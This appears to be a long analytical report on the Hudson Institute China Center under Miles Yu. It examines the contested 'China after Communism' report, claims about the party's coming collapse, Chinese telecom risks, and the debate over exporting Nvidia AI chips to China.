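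Jayadeva Ranade, who heads the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian research group, says Shea gives Hong Kong and the Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, priority over Tibetans, Uyghurs and Mongols. He believes these three peoples really want independence. In a passage he quotes, Shea makes American support for independence depend on the will of the people, regional factors and guidelines "reflecting US government interests." Ranade calls this hedging and expects the three peoples to feel let down. He also objects to Shea's unqualified statement that the Dalai Lama chose autonomy over independence, since the Dalai Lama may have done so to avoid bloodshed.

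The passage supports part of each complaint. Bertrand exaggerates, because Shea does not propose independence for every region, but she does give Washington a say in which peoples deserve its help. That condition would be hard to defend to Tibetans who had been promised self-determination.

Ranade also says the report undercounts China's Tibetans, giving 3.4 million when he puts the population at about 7 million. The lower figure may cover only the Tibet Autonomous Region. About half of China's Tibetans live in neighboring provinces, and a plan organized around the autonomous regions could easily overlook them.

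### Does the report plan to bring the party down?

Bertrand's main accusation, in *China after Communism, preparing for a post-CCP China* (2025), is that the report contains "detailed operational plans to bring about the collapse of the Chinese regime" through information operations, financial warfare and covert influence, followed by military occupation. Yu's summary instead describes a plan for the aftermath of a collapse.

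Some of Bertrand's best evidence comes from the first chapter. Its anonymous author proposes a campaign of messaging and covert influence that would begin "long before the CCP's collapse" and grow as the collapse approaches. Most of the campaign would be open, including satire of party doctrine and speeches that distinguish the people from the party. American special forces and intelligence agencies would also build networks of surrogates inside China and support cyber operations. Covert methods would "sow distrust between the party and the People's Liberation Army."

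The report's stated purpose is to keep the state and the army functioning if the party falls. This differs from plotting the party's overthrow, but the two would be hard to separate in practice. The party depends on the army to stay in power, so turning one against the other would make collapse more likely, whatever the motive.

Clarke is blunter. Under the heading "Time for America to Turn the Screws," he argues that because China's financial system depends on access to the dollar, the United States has "a lever to choose life or death for the CCP" and should use it "without apology." He is describing pressure on a government still in power. He calls for financial warfare but does not set out which sanctions to impose or in what order, so his argument is not the detailed plan that Bertrand describes.

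Bertrand's charge of occupation is weaker. He refers to 20 special operations troops in every major city, but the first chapter proposes about 20 each at the embassy in Beijing and four consulates, roughly 100 in all, with more to accompany Chinese units later. They would work with a provisional government, and the author warns that too large an American role could destroy its legitimacy. American troops could still raid weapons sites as a last resort. Chang warns against helping one Chinese faction defeat another, because earlier American attempts had "spectacularly atrocious results."

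Yu addressed the confusion about the report on his podcast on September 2, 2025, without naming Bertrand. He was responding to friends in the Chinese-speaking world who had sent suggestions after reading the report and had apparently interpreted it as Bertrand had. Yu told Tessier-Kay that the report did not deal with how the regime might fall or how to topple it, and that the center was not actively trying to bring about a collapse, "even though as much as we want to."

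Yu is right about most of the report, since the chapters on the army, the security services, minority regions, past abuses and the constitution deal with what would follow a collapse. But his denial does not fit Clarke's passage on the dollar or the covert campaign in the first chapter, and he edited both. In a January column, Yu (2025) also went beyond the aftermath, calling for an "all-out offensive across economic, military and ideological domains" and saying the West must actively dismantle China's ambitions.

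He also described the reception in English as "always very positive," which overlooks criticism from Bertrand and Ranade. He said the report had gone viral in China despite a ban but offered no figures.

### The evidence that collapse is likely

In his summary, Yu cites slowing growth, an aging population, unsold housing, youth unemployment, corruption and trade tensions. These are real strains, but governments can endure such strains for decades. Yu concedes that the People's Republic has survived earlier crises, and he gives no probability or date for a collapse.

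Clarke makes the boldest economic case, and much of his evidence is old. He uses a formula from the International Monetary Fund to estimate the foreign currency reserves China needs:

Minimum reserves = 10% of exports + 30% of short-term foreign debt + 10% of the money supply + 15% of other liabilities

The result is $2.7 trillion, well below China's official reserves of $3.2 trillion. Clarke finds a shortage only by adopting the adjustments of Hayman, a hedge fund firm run by Kyle Bass, which subtracted about $1 trillion that it considered unavailable, including $700 billion held by China's sovereign wealth fund. The reserve figures date from January 2016, yet Clarke uses them to argue that China is short of reserves "currently." When Clarke made this argument, the party had already survived for more than nine years after the supposed shortage.

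Clarke's corporate debt figures are from 2021. He also calls the party China's "shortest-lived dynasty," although the Qin dynasty lasted only about 15 years. These problems make his chapter poor evidence that a collapse was approaching in 2025, though they don't prove that China's banks are sound.

Chang goes further than Yu and writes that chaos "now looks probable." He points to the protests of late 2022, in which some people called for an end to party rule, and to the weak recovery after the lockdowns. He argues that rising expectations followed by sudden disappointment produce revolutions. He also cites a forecast that China could lose more than half its population by 2100, but a decline spread over 75 years does not show whether the government will fall soon. In his 2001 book, *The Coming Collapse of China*, Chang wrongly predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five or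 perhaps ten years.

The contributors disagree about what kind of collapse they are planning for. Fisher imagines the party falling as it comes close to dominating Asia, while Chang thinks it may already be in its terminal phase. The special forces chapter assumes that former party officials will quickly form a provisional government that can invite American help. Chang thinks chaos is the most likely outcome because he expects Xi to fight to the end.

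That disagreement affects nearly every recommendation. A provisional government could ask for a hundred American soldiers and accept conditions on a bank rescue. If rival commanders were fighting over Beijing, nobody would have the authority to do either, and a small mission to secure weapons could become a war. Yu's summary doesn't say whether the army would stay loyal to the party, split or refuse to fire, which would determine which of these outcomes occurred.

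## The center's work on technology and AI

Technology is a small part of the center's program, and none of the nine chapters of *China after Communism* deals with artificial intelligence. The center's main technology events were a 2023 panel on Chinese telecom companies and a 2024 conversation about cyber policy. Yu has discussed AI mostly on his podcast, especially in a November 2025 episode about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Yu wants the United States to keep its best AI chips away from China, and his reasons depend heavily on his view of the Chinese Communist Party.

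### Telecom equipment and cyber policy

On October 12, 2023, Yu moderated an online discussion of Chinese telecom equipment with Nathan Simington of the Federal Communications Commission, Hudson senior fellow Robert Spalding, the lawyer Sohan Dasgupta, and Joshua Steinman, who runs the security company Galvanick. According to the event announcement, Hudson Institute's *The Chinese Telecom Challenge* (2023), telecom companies under the Chinese Communist Party's control pose a "uniquely pervasive threat to American national security."

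The announcement's evidence was that thousands of American state and local governments had bought "potentially compromised" devices over two decades, and that countries hosting US military bases had turned to suppliers such as Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. These purchases show how many networks Beijing might be able to reach, but not that it has used the equipment to spy on them. There is good reason to worry even without proof of spying, because a supplier that maintains a network also updates its software, so a device that passes inspection today could be unsafe after the next update.

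The announcement recommended no particular policy. Simington had described his own position that January, two months after the FCC stopped authorizing foreign equipment that it considered dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *CES 2023* (2023) reported him saying that regulators had to protect consumers from foreign surveillance while keeping America open to global technology and trade. That position would justify excluding particular products but still allow plenty of commerce with China.

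CyberWire's *This call may be monitored* (2026) discussed a later investigation by the House Select Committee on China, which found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom remained deeply embedded in American networks. The FCC had denied or revoked their permission to sell certain services, but that did not necessarily remove their equipment. By then others at Hudson had taken up the subject. In April 2026 the institute hosted several FCC officials for an event on foreign risks to communications, with nonresident senior fellow Michael Sobolik as a moderator.

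Yu's guest at the cyber event on July 16, 2024, was Israel Soong, a National Security Council official, who said China was the only state with both the intent and the power to reshape the international order. Hudson Institute's *Leading in the Cyber Competition with China* quotes his main evidence, which was that Chinese hackers had stolen secrets from sensitive American weapons programs for more than a decade and had planted back doors that could cripple power, water, transport and communications systems in a crisis.

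Soong's remedies were almost all domestic. He wanted every critical infrastructure sector to meet baseline security standards, and he welcomed a Pentagon plan for outside assessors to certify defense contractors' cybersecurity. He also wanted more scientists and engineers. American universities awarded 435,000 bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, he said, while Chinese universities award more than four million in an average year. The ratio is about nine to one, but China has roughly four times as many people, so the gap per person is closer to two to one.

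Soong acknowledged the difference in population, and added that many talented Chinese scientists eventually move to the West. Yu, in his later warning about Chinese students, assumed that nearly all of them go home. Their disagreement affects whether U.S. policy should treat these students as talent the country could keep, as Soong's account implies, or mainly as a security risk, as Yu's does.

### Yu's answer to Jensen Huang

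Huang visited Beijing in early November 2025, while Congress was looking into Nvidia's dealings with China. He had been warning that China could win the AI race and that American export controls were making this more likely. Yu replied on November 11 in *Jensen Huang in Beijing, PLA Navy's CNS Fujian, Taiwan VP Hsiao Bi-khim*, coauthored with Tessier-Kay.

Yu said the United States "definitely" held the advantage. He accused Huang of contradicting himself about how far ahead or behind China was, and of confusing Nvidia's interests with the nation's. Yu called it "nothing but capitulation" to argue that if China is unstoppable, there is no point in restricting chips and Nvidia may as well sell them. He said Huang might be "unwittingly" repeating Chinese propaganda, and stressed that word.

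Yu's main evidence against Nvidia was the career of Zhang Jianzhong, who worked there for 14 years and left in 2020 to found Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics chips. Yu called the company Nvidia's "Frankenstein" and said it now surpassed Nvidia in some respects. He described Zhang as a Silicon Valley executive who had moved to China, but Zhang had been the general manager of Nvidia's business in China. Zhang's move shows how expertise spreads, but banning chip exports would not stop that, since he took his knowledge with him.

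The claim about Moore Threads is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Yu's case. He said that China's technological progress was "critically dependent" on the West, which is why controls should work. If a five-year-old Chinese company could already beat Nvidia at anything important, that dependence would be weaker than he thinks.

Yu's most distinctive argument was that the party's political culture holds back Chinese AI models because it does not tolerate truth and transparency. AI relies on large amounts of data, he said, and the Chinese government is "the most notorious distorter" of data. He offered the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof, saying that its model had frightened everyone when it appeared, but that now "very few people use it" and most customers outside China found it useless.

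This prediction about engineering comes from a theory of politics, and it has done poorly. Eight months later, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models like Kimi should be embraced* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described alarm in Washington over cheap Chinese models that could increasingly compete with the best products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Censorship probably does damage a Chinese model's answers about Tiananmen Square or Xi Jinping, but it has much less effect on code and mathematics, where nobody in Beijing has a reason to falsify the data.

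Yu's comparison with electric cars was weaker still. He said subsidized Chinese cars had only a small share of the world market because every major country, including EU members, was banning them. The EU taxes Chinese electric cars but does not ban them, and China makes most of the world's electric cars. If cars are a guide to AI, Chinese AI companies could do very well abroad despite trade barriers.

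Asked what Washington should do, Yu said export controls were crucial and pointed to the Cold War, when the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. He thought exceptions had done great harm since then, and gave the example of steel tariffs. The first Trump administration exempted friendly countries in 2018, which he called a mistake, and the second removed the exemptions. Yu overstated how well the Cold War controls worked when he said no company could get away with breaking them. They were effective enough to be worth having, but in the 1980s Toshiba's machine tool subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

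### From party control to denial

Yu did not set out his reasoning on chips step by step, but it is consistent with the telecom panel and his general argument about the party. It starts from the claim that the party can direct any Chinese company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 provides a legal basis for this control by requiring organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company that refused could not turn to an independent court for protection.

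A company's own intentions therefore offer little assurance. Suppose a Chinese internet company wants to buy 10,000 advanced chips to improve its shopping app. Its managers may be sincere, but if the army later wants the chips to design weapons or run cyber operations, they cannot refuse and may not be free to tell the seller. A license that depends on the buyer's promise would offer little protection. On this argument, the United States should refuse to sell the chips because it cannot control what happens to them afterward.

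The first two steps are hard to dispute. The last is more doubtful, because a government can manage access without trusting the buyer. For example, it could make Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers in friendly countries, where the operator can cut them off, or require chips that report their location. But a data center operator may be unable to tell whether a customer is training a shopping assistant or a military system, and smugglers can send chips through third countries. The last step therefore depends on how well these checks work, which nobody can judge from the nature of the party alone.

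The argument would also apply to laptops and trucks, which the army could commandeer too, yet Yu does not propose to ban every export that a soldier might use. Restricting AI chips in particular requires a further reason, presumably that they add a great deal to China's military or economic power and that China cannot easily replace them. Huang disputes the second claim.

The case for denying chips to China depends much more on how China responds than does the case for keeping Chinese telecom equipment out of sensitive American networks. Party control is a strong reason to exclude that equipment whatever Huawei does next. When an American city removes a Huawei router, it can buy one from another supplier, and Huawei loses a customer. But when Nvidia stops selling to China, its former customers have to find another supplier, and Huawei may gain them.

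### How the chip controls work

The United States restricts AI chips through licenses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets performance limits, and a company needs its permission to sell a chip above those limits to China. Rules from October 2023 score each chip by its total processing performance:

Score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

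A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these rules. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an interview with the chip policy researcher Lennart Heim, describes this as the usual game, in which regulators set a limit and companies design chips to fall right below it. The H20 scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. It also had very fast memory, which is especially useful for running a trained model, and the rules did not restrict memory speed.

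| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Score | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | No license needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | Above the limit for case-by-case review |

The Trump administration has repeatedly changed its position on selling Nvidia chips to China. It barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, shortly before the company's CEO, Jensen Huang, arrived in Beijing, according to *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025). In July, Nvidia announced that it would resume the sales. That November, Trump said Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips should go only to American customers but that China could buy lesser ones, according to *China Will Win AI Race Says Jensen Huang* (Shah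 and Dey).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned that distinction into a rule. It would now consider applications to sell China chips that scored below 21,000 and had limited memory speed, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change made the much more powerful H200 eligible. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers, and the buyer needs procedures to prevent unauthorized use.

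Yu's reasoning is an argument against this kind of managed access. The laboratory tests and the cap on volume would work whatever the buyer intended, because the checks happen before the chips leave the United States. The rules on use depend on conduct inside China, so Yu's distrust is a stronger objection to them.

Beijing can still refuse the chips that Washington has permitted. Chen's *From Missing Name to Main Character* reports that before Trump's visit in May 2026, some of his advisers did not want Huang to come. They feared that Trump would look weak if Beijing then blocked imports of the H200. In November the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller described Washington as still tightening its controls, so sellers can't count on the January terms lasting.

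### Huang's case for selling

Huang argues partly that developers who build AI on Nvidia chips also learn Nvidia's software and tend to stay with both. If Chinese developers learn to use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei can eventually sell its chips and software together to other countries. Shah and Dey quote Huang as saying a policy that makes America "lose half of the world's AI developers" does more harm than good in the long run.

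He also argues that the controls do not achieve their purpose. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he said that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun exporting its technology. He thought China had "more than ample" chips for its national security needs.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Huang has called China a US$50 billion opportunity, Taipei Times (2026) reported. His claim that China has enough chips could still hold for its military, which could meet its needs with a small share of what the country's internet companies would buy. But the figure weakens his case on the wider contest. If Chinese companies would spend US$50 billion on American chips, they presumably lack something as good at home, and the controls are holding them back.

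Jensen Huang's credibility suffered in November 2026, when he resigned after reports about his conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) observed that people could previously explain his advocacy by ordinary self-interest. But Huawei's output does not depend on Huang's motives. Mueller similarly argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the scandal let people assume the controls were wise without showing it.

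Mueller thinks the controls push Chinese companies toward local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears. He also notes that Beijing is discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips and set up a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. These steps show how badly Beijing wants its own industry, but they also suggest it would have pursued one even if the United States had sold it everything. Renewed sales might then give Nvidia a few profitable years and Chinese AI companies better chips, without keeping them dependent on America for long.

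The best evidence for Yu's position concerns manufacturing. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and saw signs that the controls were working. He rejected Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind." ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary on Huang's debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, judged that Huang exaggerated most about China's capacity to make chips.

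Better data could settle much of this, including how many advanced chips Huawei makes each year, how well they perform when thousands of them work together, and how many Nvidia chips reach China through smugglers or foreign data centers. PBS News reported that Huang told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Yu cited no figures on these points in his podcast. McGuire's evidence would have supported his argument better than DeepSeek's supposed failure.

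### Is it a race?

Yu also criticized Huang for saying that it did not matter whether China or the United States won the AI race. "If China wins the AI," he replied, "there would be no NVIDIA pretty soon." Huang rejects the idea that AI is a contest with one winner. He told Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should be free to use China's "excellent" open models.

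Some evidence supports a more economic view of Chinese policy. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 is largely about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. If most of the benefit comes from widespread use, as it did with electricity, a lead of a few months at the frontier may not be decisive. "Race" is a better description if the most advanced systems give their owner a large military or cyber advantage before others catch up. China could be pursuing both growth and military power, and we can't infer its army's intentions from its plans for hospitals.

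Jason Hsu, a Hudson senior fellow and former Taiwanese legislator who is not among the China Center's listed experts, also accepts the idea of competition but favors a different policy. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, published in the *New York Times* in 2026, Hsu noted that China had spent three years giving away its most capable AI. Chinese authorities were now reportedly discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their best models. He expected Washington to want a ban of its own and thought that would be a mistake.

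Hsu wants America and its allies to release their own open-weight models, which users can download, modify and run on their own machines. He wants new versions released on a dependable schedule, so that people who build on an American model know that a better one is coming. He reasons that developers adopt models that are good, available and likely to last.

Yet Hsu also assumes that Beijing can tell private companies what to do with their models. He treats this as a weakness in China's offer, since the party could order a company to cut off customers in other countries. Yu's premise can therefore support an effort to win customers by being more reliable just as well as it supports denying China technology. Hsu's proposal concerns models, however, and someone could accept all of it and still oppose selling China the chips to train better ones.

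Nury Turkel, another Hudson scholar, is closer to Yu. Hudson promoted his 2025 memo on AI and export controls as explaining how America could combat Chinese authoritarianism, keep its technological dominance and make AI serve democratic values. Yu has also been absent from most of Hudson's events on AI. Riley Walters, a senior fellow, moderated Hudson's *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025). In January 2026 Joel Scanlon, Hudson's executive vice president, hosted the State Department's Jacob Helberg for Hudson's *Pax Silica* (2026), about an American-led agreement with six other countries on a secure supply chain for chips and AI. The agreement resembles the collective Cold War approach that Yu admires, although its stated aim is to build supply chains among friends.

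### Technical and safety research

The China Center does not appear to have done any technical research on AI or any research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Neither subject appears among Yu's events through July 2026 or in the episode descriptions of his podcast, *China Insider*, from March 2025 to March 2026. When AI comes up in those descriptions, it is usually as part of another story, as in the January 2026 episode on what a trade deal with Taiwan meant for semiconductors and AI.

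The nearest thing to safety work is a September 2025 interview, listed in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of miles yu*, in which Yu and Steven Quay discussed the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Quay is a Hudson senior fellow who runs the drug company Atossa Therapeutics. They also discussed Chinese military doctrine and criticized the lack of global rules for AI-enabled biotechnology. Such rules would need Beijing's participation and a way to verify its compliance. Verification is especially important given Yu's distrust of the party's promises.
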